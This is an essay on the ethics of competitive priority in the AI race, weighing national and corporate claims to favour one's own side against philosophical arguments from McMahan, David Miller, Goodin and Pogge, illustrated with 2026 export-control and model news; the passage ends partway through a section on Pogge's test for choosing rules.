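# Putting one's own side first in AI competition: when it is legitimate, and who sets the rules

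## What it means to put one's own side first in AI

Companies and countries compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and their leaders often argue that their company's or country's success deserves more weight than a rival's. *Competitive priority* means giving extra weight to the interests or success of one's own side when competing with others. The *own side* is the company, country or alliance for which someone claims that priority. Such claims affect how strictly governments regulate AI, who can buy the chips it runs on, who writes the international rules, and whether developers slow down when the technology worries them.

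President Donald Trump made such a claim in September 2026, when a reporter asked whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. According to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave a reason, saying that losing the edge to China "would be a national security threat."

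Companies can also put their own side first. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, believes that AI may be among the most dangerous technologies in history, but develops it anyway. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the values the company wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith call this "a calculated bet". They argue that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

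Both claims leave out a good deal. Trump's talk of winning implies that the contest has an end, and it may not. The race to the moon finished in public view, as Scott points out in *Beyond the Space Race*. But AI development is continuous, and even artificial general intelligence, the usual candidate for a finish line, has no agreed definition. Staying a few months ahead could still be worthwhile in a contest that never ends, for instance if it gave defenders time to repair software before attackers had an equally capable model. But anyone who argues for staying ahead has to explain what the lead is for, and "whoever wins AI wins" doesn't do that.

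Anthropic's argument has a different gap. Several developers can be "at the frontier" at once, so a reason for a careful company to be among them is not yet a reason for it to beat the others, though people easily mistake one for the other. The argument is also conditional, and it depends on Anthropic's own judgement about which of its competitors are less careful.

### What the competitors build, and who they are

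An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data, a process called training. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. *Frontier models* are the most capable models of their time, and a *frontier developer* is a company that builds them. *Compute* means the chips and computing capacity used to train and run models. Developers can own compute or rent it from a data centre in another country.

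Some developers keep their model's weights private and sell access to the model over the internet, while others publish the weights. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define an *open-weight model* as one whose weights the public can download, and distinguish it from an open source model, whose developer also releases materials such as the code and training data. Keeping weights private does not fully protect a model, because a rival can attempt *distillation*, which is training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. *Export controls* are government limits on selling or transferring goods, technology or services abroad. In AI, they apply mainly to advanced chips.

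In late 2026 the strongest closed models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta, Amazon and SpaceX's AI arm compete with them. The best-known Chinese developers include Moonshot, DeepSeek and the electronics maker Xiaomi. In October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights within two weeks. In *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, Franzen (2026) expected it to become the top open-weight model in the world.

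The gap between the United States and China in AI depends on what one counts. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that the new Chinese model scored 55 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 each for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But a *lead* usually means how far ahead in time one side's best models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to reach scores that closed models reached earlier. On 3 December, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. So the United States leads overall but trails China in open-weight models.

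Capability is not the only thing worth measuring either, since a country could have the most capable model and still lose on price. Chinese developers are competing on other kinds of progress, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's policy. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans want Trump to back low-cost American models for the sake of economic security.

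Governments compete in AI too. The American and Chinese governments compete over chips and supply chains as well as models, and both look for AI partners in Southeast Asia, as CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) describes. Each has also expressed concern about what the other's AI could do to it, according to Associated Press' *China and the US are Competing for AI Dominance* (2026). A competition also affects *outsiders*, people who are not on any competing side. Most of the world's population falls into this group.

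### Stating a claim in full

We can judge a claim to competitive priority once the claimant specifies whom they favour, over whom, by what act, by how much, and for what purpose.

One's own side in AI can mean a single country or a country and its allies. The American government has used both meanings in presenting its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. *Noteworthy* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reprints parts of the plan with comments from the think tank's researchers. In the full text, "the United States and its allies" must win. In the government's short online summary, the *AI Action Plan*, "our Nation will win", and the benefits go to the American people. An ally might reasonably ask which version applies. Vivek Chilukuri, one of the CNAS commentators, sees a tension between declaring "dominance" as the goal and wanting allies to build on American technology,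 since foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies.

"By how much" covers two quantities. One is the size of the lead the claimant wants. In a July 2026 interview reported in IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026), Trump said that the United States was "substantially number one" but did not name a margin that would be enough. The other is how much harm to other people the claimant will accept to get that lead. Someone who counts an American job as worth two foreign ones holds a very different position from someone who doesn't count the foreign ones at all, though both can say "America first".

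The end matters because it supplies the reason for putting one's own side first. A *partial reason* holds only for people with a special tie to those favoured, such as fellow citizens. Johnson's reason is partial, because a threat to American security gives Americans a motive that Brazilians need not share. An *impartial reason*, such as "this developer is safer", is one that people on any side could accept. Anthropic's argument relies on one. Politicians often mix the two kinds. Trump, for example, also suggested that winning would help address the dangers of AI, which would matter to Brazilians too if true.

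### Four kinds of act

Putting one's own side first can mean quite different things in practice, and a defence that works for one act may fail for another.

The mildest way to put one's own side first is to invest in one's own progress. A government speeds up permits for data centres or pays for academics' computing time, and a company hires researchers. This harms rivals only by giving them a stronger competitor, but it may harm other people too. ABC11 reports Americans of both parties complaining about lost farmland, pressure on water supplies and rising electricity bills as data centres spread, and if the investment produces a dangerous model, people in other countries will also be in danger. The investor therefore owes an explanation mainly to neighbours and to those who share the risk.

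Withholding help means declining to give a rival something useful. A developer does this when it keeps its weights private. The usual defence is that the rival had no right to the help, and between commercial competitors that is normally enough. The defence is weaker when the developer would lose little by helping and the help would protect everyone, as with a method for stopping a model from assisting terrorists.

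Hindering a rival goes further, because it leaves the rival with fewer options than it would have had without interference. Export controls show how close hindering can come to withholding. If the United States is the own side, refusing to let American chips go to China looks like withholding. But *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a loophole that let Chinese companies remotely use chips they could not buy. On 15 November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule against this that covers data centres in third countries. The operator of a foreign data centre may be willing to rent out its machines, and a government that prevents the rental is hindering. That government needs to show a harm serious enough to justify stopping other people's dealings.

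Writing rules that favour oneself needs more defence than other ways of putting one's own side first. *Background rules* are the laws, treaties, standards and practices within which competitors act, and a *rule-maker* is anyone acting to design, interpret or enforce them, even if also a competitor. The American government expects whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to set global standards, and gives this as a reason to want the largest. Askell and Carlsmith write that commercial success gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms. Neither ambition is sinister in itself, since somebody has to write standards. But a rule binds people who did not choose it, including the rivals it disadvantages, and they have no reason to obey it just because it helps the rule-maker win.

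One measure can involve several of these acts. For example, an export control both sets a rule and hinders rivals, and the government that imposes it is also a competitor.

### Legal, prudent and legitimate

A priority is *legal* if the applicable law permits the act that carries it out. It is *prudent* if the act is likely to serve the claimant's aims once others have reacted. It is *legitimate* if the people it burdens could not reasonably object to it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon based a theory of right and wrong on roughly this test.

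Whether a policy is legal, whether it is prudent and whether others could reasonably object to it are separate questions, and the answers often differ. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for *pacing*, deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Within a week subscribers to AI services had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI arm and Google, alleging, in the Associated Press summary, that the companies had made an illegal agreement to slow down. A court can decide whether competition law forbids such an agreement, but that would not settle whether the subscribers, or anyone else, could reasonably object to a slower and safer industry. Chilukuri's criticism of "dominance" is about prudence. He thinks partnerships that respect allies' sovereignty will work better than expecting dependence, which is advice that even a wholly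 selfish government could take.

Legitimacy is the hardest of the three to settle, mostly because of the word "reasonably". A company that loses customers to a better model is worse off, but it has no reasonable complaint, because it entered the market hoping to do the same to others. The November export rule is a harder case. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian company could complain that it now needs permission where an American competitor in the same city may need only to have the sale reported. The US government answers that chips sent to these countries may end up in China. Whether the complaint is still reasonable depends on how often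 that happens, whether a narrower rule would prevent it, and whether American-owned data centres really are safer customers.

A competition must meet certain conditions, called *fairness conditions*, before competitors may favour their own side within it. A footballer, for example, may try to win because the referee is neutral and the other team can try just as hard. Trying to win is harder to excuse without such conditions.

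### A slogan rewritten

"America must win the AI race" can turn into many full claims. One of them would be:

> The US government should put the protection of people in the United States and allied countries before the commercial interests of Chinese AI developers. It should require licences for those developers to buy or rent advanced chips. The aim is to keep the best American models at least six months ahead in finding software flaws, so that defenders can repair critical systems first. The government should drop the requirement if the harm to third countries outweighs that benefit.

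No official has put it this way, and many people who like the slogan would reject the claim. Some would want a longer lead or leave out the allies, and others would drop the last clause. The long version makes these disagreements visible. It can also turn out to be false, because six months may be too short to repair anything, or the licences may not produce a six-month lead.

Neither political philosophy nor AI policy has an established procedure for judging such claims. The questions below borrow from both. They are ordered for convenience, with the easiest to answer first, since there is little point in measuring a lead before knowing what anyone wants it for.

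1. What exactly is the claim, in all five parts?
2. What reason supports it, and is that reason partial or impartial?
3. Is the claimant competing under the background rules, or acting as a rule-maker?
4. Does the competition meet fairness conditions, for outsiders as well as for rivals?
5. Would the lead bring about the stated end, and what risks would the attempt create?

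## What reasons can justify favouring one's own side

Most people think that a government may do more for its own citizens than for foreigners, and also that foreigners matter just as much as citizens. Philosophers have long argued over whether these beliefs are consistent, often when discussing foreign aid, where favouring citizens means giving foreigners less. Competition over AI can also mean hindering foreigners or putting them in danger, and an argument for spending tax money at home may not justify that.

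### Equal worth and special reasons

Suppose A has something scarce to give away, and B and C both want it. C needs it more, but only B has a special relationship with A. *Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism* uses this case to show how belief in equality and belief in special relationships seem to conflict, since equality favours C and the relationship favours B.

In *The Limits of National Partiality*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (1997) argues that partiality conflicts less with people's equal worth than it seems to. How we ought to treat someone depends partly on their worth, which is the same for everyone, and partly on our relationship to them. A mother can feed her own son first without thinking him more valuable than the boy next door, because she has a reason to feed her son that her neighbour lacks. Philosophers call partial reasons like hers *agent-relative* and impartial reasons *agent-neutral*.

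If nationality gives people reasons to favour their own nation, it does so in every nation. McMahan calls the view that only one's own nation may favour itself "not worth discussing". So if Americans have a reason of this kind to want an American lead in AI, Chinese people have an equally good reason to want a Chinese lead. These reasons may explain why both governments compete, but neither government can use them to show that the other is wrong to compete.

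It remains open whether nationality gives anyone such a reason. Nearly everyone accepts that parents may favour their children, and most people condemn favouring members of one's own race. McMahan places nations somewhere between families and races. Defenders of nationalism prefer to compare nations to families, and critics prefer to compare them to races, but he thinks neither comparison settles much, because special relationships differ too much from one another. We have to look at what a shared nationality consists of.

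### McMahan's three candidates

One defence of partiality holds that morality should make room for the *personal point of view*, from which each of us cares more about some people than others. McMahan doubts that this can justify favouring a nation. If caring more were enough, a racist who cared more about his own race would be justified in favouring it. A father who stops caring about his daughter still has a duty to her, because the duty comes from their relationship. By the same reasoning, an official's love of country does not in itself give him a reason to favour it.

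A second, *instrumental* defence is that special relationships do people good, and they involve favouritism. This works well for love, since nobody can love everyone equally and a life without love would be poor. Belonging to a nation can also give people security and self-esteem, and it makes them more willing to sacrifice for fellow citizens they will never meet. But national feeling often brings hostility to outsiders, which McMahan counts against it. He thinks people could get most of the benefits with less of the hostility from a mixture of attachments, to a region, a profession or a cause as well as a country. He calls this *complex identification*, and admits he has not shown that most people are capable of it.

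His rejection of the instrumental defence therefore depends on an unsettled question of psychology. Even if the defence succeeded, it would give only modest support to claims about AI, because the benefits come from belonging to a nation, not from that nation having the best models. Norwegians, for example, have a strong sense of solidarity even though Norway has no frontier AI developer.

The remaining possibility is that the relationship itself matters, apart from any good it does. McMahan first considers what members of a nation have in common. Psychologists have found that people favour others who they are told also tend to overestimate the number of dots on a screen, so a feeling of fellowship does not prove that a tie matters.

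Shared values look like a more promising reason to favour one's own side than dots, but some Americans don't hold the values that people call American, and many foreigners do. Shared values also seem too weak to create duties. Two philosophers who both prize rational argument may enjoy helping each other, but neither owes the other help, and either could stop valuing rational argument at any time.

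Fair play and gratitude are the reasons that survive McMahan's examination. People who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe the other participants their share of the work. They also owe gratitude to the nation as a whole for their language, institutions and much of their outlook, and they meet this obligation by keeping those things in good order for the next generation. Helping particular compatriots is one way to do this, though the obligation is to the nation.

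Gerbrand Hoogvliet's *Patriotic Bias and Institutional Coercion* (2011) raises a good objection to the argument from gratitude. Owing a debt of gratitude doesn't settle how to repay it, so people need not repay it by favouring compatriots. McMahan himself allows that a citizen might best serve a deficient nation by borrowing virtues from other cultures. In AI, gratitude gives Americans a fairly clear reason to protect their courts, elections and power grid from an attacker with a capable model. It is much harder to justify seeking the largest share of the world market on the same grounds.

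### David Miller on nationality

The political theorist David Miller thinks that nationality can support more than this. His *In Defence of Nationality* (1993) argues that national identity is properly part of a person's identity, that it creates limited obligations to fellow nationals, and that it justifies claims to political self-determination. According to Ali Can Seven's *David Miller's Nationalism* (2017), Miller thinks a relationship creates special duties when it is valuable in itself, the duties are an essential part of it, and it is not inherently unjust. Friendship meets these conditions, since someone who never helped a friend in trouble would hardly be a friend, but a criminal gang does not, because it is inherently immoral however loyal its members are.

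Nationality is less obviously like friendship. Nils Holtug, another philosopher, objects that it would be obscene for a rescuer who could save only one of two drowning children to ask which was a compatriot. Miller, in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, replies that this objection treats nationality as a set of shared tastes. He agrees that saving a fellow Swede first would be bizarre if Swedes shared only a love of pickled herring and IKEA furniture. But he thinks that having a national identity means being committed to a group of people and expecting the same commitment from them. On this view, a Swedish rescuer saves a fellow Swede first because he would expect the other to follow a similar rule if their places were reversed.

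Miller also answers the complaint that nationality is morally arbitrary because nobody chooses where to be born. He replies that an unchosen feature can still be relevant. An actor doesn't choose to have blue eyes, for example, but they matter if the script calls for them. Miller is right about this, but showing that nationality is relevant takes a further argument.

That argument has to rest on reciprocity, which explains why the arrangement is fair to Swedes but does little to justify it to the child left in the water, who gets nothing from it. Hoogvliet accepts that compatriots have duties of the kind Miller describes, but thinks they are weak enough for other concerns to override.

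People who appeal to reciprocity also owe something in return. An American who puts up with a noisy data centre next door to help her country lead in AI may ask what the rest of the country will do for her. If the gains go mainly to shareholders, many of them abroad, the people asking for her sacrifice can't appeal to mutual commitment.

### Starting from equality

Cosmopolitans think that everyone has the same moral standing wherever they live, but they can still accept some priority for compatriots. Boston Review's *Patriotism for Cosmopolitans* states that the justification for this priority has to be reasonable from a point of view that treats all interests with equal concern. Robert Goodin and Richard Miller have each tried to offer such a justification.

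Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, begins by observing that governments may do things to their own citizens that they may not do to foreigners, although philosophers usually assume that special treatment means better treatment. Governments can draft citizens living abroad and tax their earnings there. They can let a factory's fumes damage property at home, but not across the border. American law at the time limited the liability of a nuclear plant's operator to $560 million, but Goodin points out that if a meltdown at the Fermi reactor in Detroit had spread pollution to Canada, international law would not have recognised that limit on what Canadians could recover.

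One explanation is that a country resembles a club, whose members accept burdens because they share the benefits. Goodin thinks this fits the pattern of duties but is wrong about who counts as a member. Many countries deny full membership to foreign workers who have contributed for years. They also give full membership to people with severe disabilities who will always receive more than they contribute, and nearly everyone thinks that is right. So mutual benefit can't be what makes someone a compatriot.

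Goodin himself thinks that everyone has general duties to everyone else, and that countries are a way of dividing up those duties. If a swimmer is drowning and everyone on the beach rushes in, several people may drown, so it is better to appoint a lifeguard. Similarly, a hospital assigns each patient a particular doctor. The doctor gives her own patients priority without thinking they matter more than other patients, who have their own doctors.

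This justifies priority only while the other patients have doctors. If a clerical error leaves a patient without one, the whole staff becomes responsible for that patient. Goodin thinks people and resources are assigned to states so imperfectly that giving compatriots priority is often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong.

On his account, American officials may concentrate on protecting Americans from AI-assisted attacks because other governments are protecting their own people. If a government can't protect its people, some of that duty falls back on whoever can help. A country with a large lead in AI could therefore owe outsiders more than a country with no lead, because it can do more to help them.

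McMahan objects to explanations of this type that no parent thinks of responsibility for a child as a matter of administrative efficiency. That seems right about parents, but fellow citizens who are strangers to each other are in a different position. It is fairly accurate to say that a state is responsible for its citizens because somebody had to be, and the task fell to that state.

Richard Miller distinguishes respect from concern in his essay "Cosmopolitan Respect and Patriotic Concern". In his example, which Hoogvliet uses to explain the distinction, he owes the girl across the street the same respect as his daughter, but not the same concern. On his account, a choice fails to show equal respect if it breaks every set of shared rules that everyone could freely accept without losing self-respect. Compatriots share a society that they mostly didn't choose and whose burdens they must carry.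 If their government gave their needs no priority, it would be asking them to cooperate on terms that the worst off could not accept with self-respect. Miller concludes that most tax-financed aid should go to compatriots, even though foreigners are equally valuable.

Hoogvliet objects that "equal respect" is too vague to determine how much priority a government should give its own citizens. He prefers the philosopher Michael Blake's argument that a state must justify its coercion to everyone under its laws. The poorest could reasonably accept that coercion only if the state paid attention to how they fare compared with their fellow citizens. Hoogvliet adds that international institutions coerce people too, so they have a similar but weaker duty to people everywhere.

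Both arguments help settle who should come first when a government shares out the gains from AI. If a new model puts American translators out of work, the US government has a particular duty to them because it makes them live under the laws that allowed this to happen. But neither argument justifies keeping Chinese translators from using the model. Blake's reasoning may count against such restrictions. If applying the November export rule to data centres in third countries is coercion, the US government owes their operators a justification too.

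### Helping one's own and harming others

These arguments are about whom to help, and most of them give much less support to harming anyone else. McMahan shows that even a parent's permission to favour her own child has limits. She may buy her child an expensive present when the same money would do more good for poorer children. If she can't save everyone, she may rescue her own child instead of two strangers. But she may not kill an innocent child to provide the transplants that would save her own two. McMahan expects the limits on favouring compatriots to be stricter, because the tie is weaker.

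Goodin reaches a similar limit from international law, in which the duty to leave foreigners as we found them is much stronger than the duty to help them. David Miller believes that human rights constrain what people owe their nation, although Seven doubts that this fits with Miller's account of where duties come from. Richard Miller's argument concerns aid, so it doesn't justify harm. Thomas Pogge, a philosopher of global justice, also limits partiality that affects the fairness of the rules themselves.

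Much of what governments do in AI counts as helping their own side. Training more engineers, for example, takes nothing that belongs to anyone else. But if a government lets a developer skip safety tests to keep a lead, and criminals then use the model to shut down hospitals in Canada, the harm looks more like factory fumes crossing a border than a failure to send aid.

*Endangering* foreigners is harder to judge than harming them, because almost everything a country does puts them at some risk, including flying airliners over their towns. Neither McMahan nor Goodin says how much risk a country may impose for its own benefit. One rough test is whether the country could justify imposing the same risk on some of its own people for the benefit of others. If a risk would be too great to impose on people in Ohio for the benefit of people in Texas, it is too great to impose on people in Ontario.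 People in Ontario may even have the stronger complaint, since people in Ohio at least share a treasury with Texans and vote in the same national elections.

A government may do things to stop someone from sabotaging a power station that it could not do to gain a commercial advantage. The attacker is not innocent, unlike the child in McMahan's transplant case. But the same chips train AI models for military hackers and for cancer researchers, so a restriction aimed at the hackers has to be justifiable to the researchers as well. Preferring our own researchers is not enough to justify it.

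Emergencies also increase what compatriots owe one another. *And Who is My Neighbour?*, published by the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics, argues that obligations to the nation become very extensive when its existence is in danger. In normal times, they are mostly those of good citizenship, which include paying taxes fairly and opposing the government when it harms fellow citizens. A politician who calls losing the AI race a threat to national security is therefore asking for more than patriotism usually requires, and needs to show that the danger is that serious.

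### Swapping the names

Someone who favours their own side and wants support from people on other sides needs an impartial reason. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) separates two arguments for racing to build artificial general intelligence. The first is that a country should race out of self-interest, because a rival that got there first might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, an edge large enough to threaten everyone else's security. The second is that the country morally ought to race, which, if morality counts everyone equally, requires that its victory be much better for the world. Only the second argument gives people in other countries, such as Kenya, a reason to want that country to win.

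In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made several arguments for an American lead, including one of the second kind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his view that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can give up part of it to spend longer on safety. People in any country could want that, provided the leader really would spend the time on safety.

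"Democracies should lead" is also meant as an impartial reason. As McMahan's discussion of national virtues shows, if a nation's qualities are objectively admirable and justify favouring its members, outsiders have the same reason to favour them. This gives Americans no more reason to favour America than anyone else has. If America lost those qualities and another country gained them, the same reason would justify favouring that country instead.

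Swapping the countries tests whether a claimant's reason for favouring one side is impartial. If China had free elections, independent courts and newspapers that could investigate its AI programme, and the United States had lost all three, would the claimant want China to lead? If so, the reason is impartial. If not, the claimant favours the United States at least partly because it is their own country. They may still be able to defend that priority, for example as a duty to protect fellow citizens, but they should not expect people in other countries, such as Brazil, to share it.

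Partial reasons must also hold when the sides are swapped. Someone who says that the American government should protect Americans first has to accept that a Chinese official may say the same about people in China. Otherwise, they are claiming a privilege for their own side. McMahan discusses this as *formal impartiality*. A principle such as "everyone should be loyal to their own nation" favours no nation in particular, even though each person who follows it will favour one.

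| | Partial reason | Impartial reason |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "We must protect our own citizens first" | "Democracies should lead" |
| Who has the reason | People with the tie | Anyone, if the facts are right |
| What a rival may reply | "And we must protect ours" | "Then we should lead if we become more democratic" |
| What defeats it | The tie is too weak, or the act wrongs outsiders | The facts are wrong, or they change |

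The test applies to policies as well as slogans. The November export rule covers Brazil, which is a democracy, so "democracies should lead" can't be the whole reason for it. The worry that chips will end up in China is a separate reason and needs its own evidence. Likewise, anyone who thinks democracies should lead ought to be content with a French lead, other things being equal.

A claimant can cheat by choosing a description that only one country fits. "The country that put people on the moon should lead" technically passes the swap, but having reached the moon does nothing to make an AI model safer. "Democracy" is a better description, but it can still be a poor guide to whether voters, courts and legislators can control what the winner does, which is presumably what matters.

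*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that winning a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might endanger democracy in the United States. One company, a project leader or part of the national security establishment would hold a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, which would make a coup easier. A race would also leave less time for political oversight. On that argument, the claim that democracies should lead is a reason to prefer a slower American programme that Congress could supervise to a secret crash programme. Whether a democratic lead would be safer in practice is a question of evidence, which can't be settled by swapping the names of the two sides in the argument.

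The test also misses some people, because a person can sincerely say yes to a hypothetical that will never require them to give anything up. What the claimant has already done is more informative, such as whether they have supported an ally's developer over one at home, or said in advance which facts would change their mind.

### What a company can claim

Companies have special ties too. Goodin notes that the standard lists of special relationships include clients and co-workers as well as compatriots. He adds that a contract can create a duty where none existed. For example, he had no duty to let a lodger live in his house until they signed a lease. Similarly, managers who accept investors' money on agreed terms owe those investors something they don't owe the public, and an employer owes its staff fair pay and safe conditions.

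These ties justify working hard for the company. But a contract between two people can't reduce what either of them owes to a third. If managers would have no right to endanger the public for their own benefit, promising investors a profit doesn't give them one. Goodin says a lawyer may press a client's case as hard as possible only if everyone else has a lawyer. AI companies usually don't meet a similar condition, because the people their models might harm have nobody to represent them at board meetings.

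The stronger arguments for favouring compatriots mostly don't apply to companies. Shareholders aren't born into a company the way most citizens are born into a country, and anyone unhappy with a listed company can sell their shares. The arguments of Richard Miller and Blake give a company no special duty to its investors, because it doesn't make them live under its laws. McMahan thinks that, outside the family, freely chosen ties can justify partiality better than ties of birth. This supports loyalty among colleagues who believe in their work. But many investors hold shares in several competing developers and have little reason to care which of them wins.

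A company might instead appeal to what it owes its country. It has benefited from public research, courts and schools, so fair play gives it a reason to pay its taxes, obey the law and perhaps help with national defence. Companies often reverse the argument and suggest that their country should favour them. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, describes how industry witnesses connected AI with American values and with competition between countries. The study calls this "AI nationalism", adapting a term from the investor Ian Hogarth. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the connection by talking about small business.

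A passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says more bluntly that the story of an American race with China is increasingly used to justify policies that benefit AI companies at the expense of the rest of society, and that many of the people telling it stand to gain. Their interest doesn't make the story false. But the passage also says that the race to artificial general intelligence is mainly between companies based in the United States. If so, wanting America to lead gives the public no reason to care which company comes first.

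The name-swapping test also works on companies. When a chief executive says that the government should speed up permits for the company's data centres so that America stays ahead, the test is to ask whether speeding up a domestic competitor's permits would be just as good. If the executive says no, the executive has a reason other than America's lead. That reason may be impartial, such as the company's greater care with dangerous models, which the executive would then have to show. Or the company may want to sell more, which is normal for a company but gives taxpayers no reason to help.

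## Whether those who write the rules may favour their own side

People expect a company to want permits for its data centres before its rivals get theirs. They would object, though, if one of its managers sat on the committee that writes the permit rules and drafted them to make those rivals wait.

Thomas Pogge (2024), in *Política interna mundial*, makes the same distinction for countries. He thinks governments may compete hard for their own people, but may not favour them when helping to make or run the rules of the competition. If he is right, even a good reason for favouring compatriots, such as gratitude, does not justify doing so when a government acts as a rule-maker.

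### Pogge's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Everyone has equal worth, but in private life people may still give extra weight to those close to them.
2. In a public role, such as making or running a society's rules, they may give those people no extra weight at all.
3. Making or running international rules is a public role of the same kind.
4. In an international role, the people one must not favour include one's compatriots.

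It follows that someone who designs, interprets or enforces international rules may not favour their own country. Pogge calls doing so *national nepotism*.

The first two premises come from everyday morality. A mother may spend her money on her own children, but as a head teacher she must not give weight to her son's wish for good marks, and as an official awarding public contracts she must not favour his company. Pogge thinks something similar applies to her as a citizen. Suppose her country is debating whether schools should give extra help to girls and to children who are not white. She may oppose the help because she thinks it unfair. But if she opposes it only because her own children are white boys, and would support it if they were girls, even people on her side of the debate should find her reasoning objectionable.

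Pogge finds it astonishing that many countries accept such a demanding rule. He thinks it took centuries of cultural conflict, and that rivalry between societies helped, because a society where people give jobs to their relatives wastes talent and falls behind. Humanity as a whole has no competitor, so the same pressure won't produce impartial international rules.

Pogge cites the presidency of the World Bank as evidence that governments behave differently abroad. The US government goes to great trouble to keep an American in the post. Texans make much less effort to put a Texan in the White House, although the US president is far more powerful than the Bank's. Pogge argues that this is because Texans know a Texan president can't do much for Texas, whereas everyone expects an American to run the Bank with American interests in mind.

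Deep-sea mining is a clearer case of states rewriting rules for their own benefit. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea required companies that mined the international seabed to pay an annual fee of $1 million and a share of their profits. The United States and other industrialised countries, whose companies had the best prospects of mining there, objected to the mining terms, partly because they wanted more influence over how the system was run. A 1994 agreement met their objections and removed both requirements.

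The third premise needs the most defence. A head teacher's job is to serve all her pupils, but a trade negotiator's job is to represent her country, and the other negotiators know this. Pogge admits that most people think a negotiator is allowed, or even required, to favour her country. He therefore can't appeal to what her role already requires and has to show that the role should change.

Some philosophers think equality makes its strongest demands only within a state. Blake bases this view on coercion, and he thinks international arrangements don't coerce people. Pogge, in *Cosmopolitanism*, replies that trade treaties require governments to stop companies from making cheap copies of patented medicines. These rules coerce a patient who needs one of those medicines just as much as a domestic rule would. Thomas Nagel adds that a state claims to act in its citizens' name and expects them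 to accept its authority. Pogge answers that, on this view, a tyrant could escape the demands of justice by making no such claim.

The reply to Blake is the best support for the third premise, because people who must obey a rule are owed a reason that holds for them too, whatever the negotiator's employer tells her to do.

### Reasons a rule-maker must ignore

Pogge argues that public duties require officials to set certain private loyalties aside entirely, which is stricter than saying that the duties usually outweigh the loyalties. He draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of an *exclusionary reason*, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, even if they would normally be good ones. The contracting officer has an ordinary reason to choose the best bid and an exclusionary reason to ignore the fact that one of the bidders is her son.

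The difference matters when the bids are close. Suppose her son's bid for a million-dollar contract is $500 higher than the best one, and his company will fail without the work. If she were weighing reasons, his livelihood might well outweigh $500 of public money. But an exclusionary reason bars her from considering his livelihood at all, however much it matters to her.

Favouring one's own side is ruled out even when two options are equally good. Pogge describes a milder view, on which someone choosing between bids could pick her son's if it was exactly as good as another. He thinks most people are stricter, and would respect her more if she tossed a coin or refused to decide. Suppose diplomats are choosing between two equally good methods for testing AI models, and one country's companies already use one of them. The milder view allows that country's diplomats to pick the familiar method,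 while the stricter view implies that they should leave the choice to someone else.

The officer has to set aside her son's interests only when acting in her official role. After work she can help him write a better bid for someone else's contract. In Pogge's account, this is a sensible division of labour. A tax code can limit inequality better than individual shoppers can, so the tax code should be designed with inequality in mind and people left to shop as they like. In the same way, fair international rules would leave governments freer to look after their own people.

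### Common, lofty and explanatory nationalism

Pogge's earlier essay *The bounds of nationalism* (1996) distinguishes two kinds of priority that people claim for their own country. *Common nationalism* is the view that citizens and governments may care more about the survival and flourishing of their own state, culture and compatriots. *Lofty nationalism* is the view that they may care more about justice in their own state and about wrongs done to its members. An American official who wants data-centre jobs to go to Americans is a common nationalist. A campaigner who fights biased software in American courts before looking at Brazilian courts is a lofty nationalist, and many people would admire her for it.

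Pogge argues that both priorities are limited in scope, and that neither can justify the inequalities between countries. A defender of those inequalities might answer that foreigners did not cause them. Pogge calls this third view *explanatory nationalism*, which attributes poverty and oppression to domestic causes such as bad institutions, incompetent policies and corrupt elites. If it were true, rich countries' partiality would at worst be a failure to help, which is much easier to defend than causing harm.

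In *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?*, the philosopher Mathias Risse reports Pogge's comparison between explaining poverty by domestic causes alone and studying pupils' results while ignoring the quality of the teaching. Risse agrees that domestic causes can't explain everything, but he thinks that global causes can't either, and that economists who emphasise a country's institutions can still ask how foreigners shaped them. This is a fair correction, because a foreign government's refusal to license chips may be part of the reason a country has little AI research, but licences won't help much if the electricity keeps failing.

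### A test for choosing between two rules

Pogge also proposes a test for the content of rules. Suppose some people would do better under a first rule and others under a second. If those who do better under the first rule are more numerous, worse off and more affected by the choice, then treating everyone as equals requires the first rule. "Worse off" here means that even under the first rule, they would have less than the other group would have under the second.

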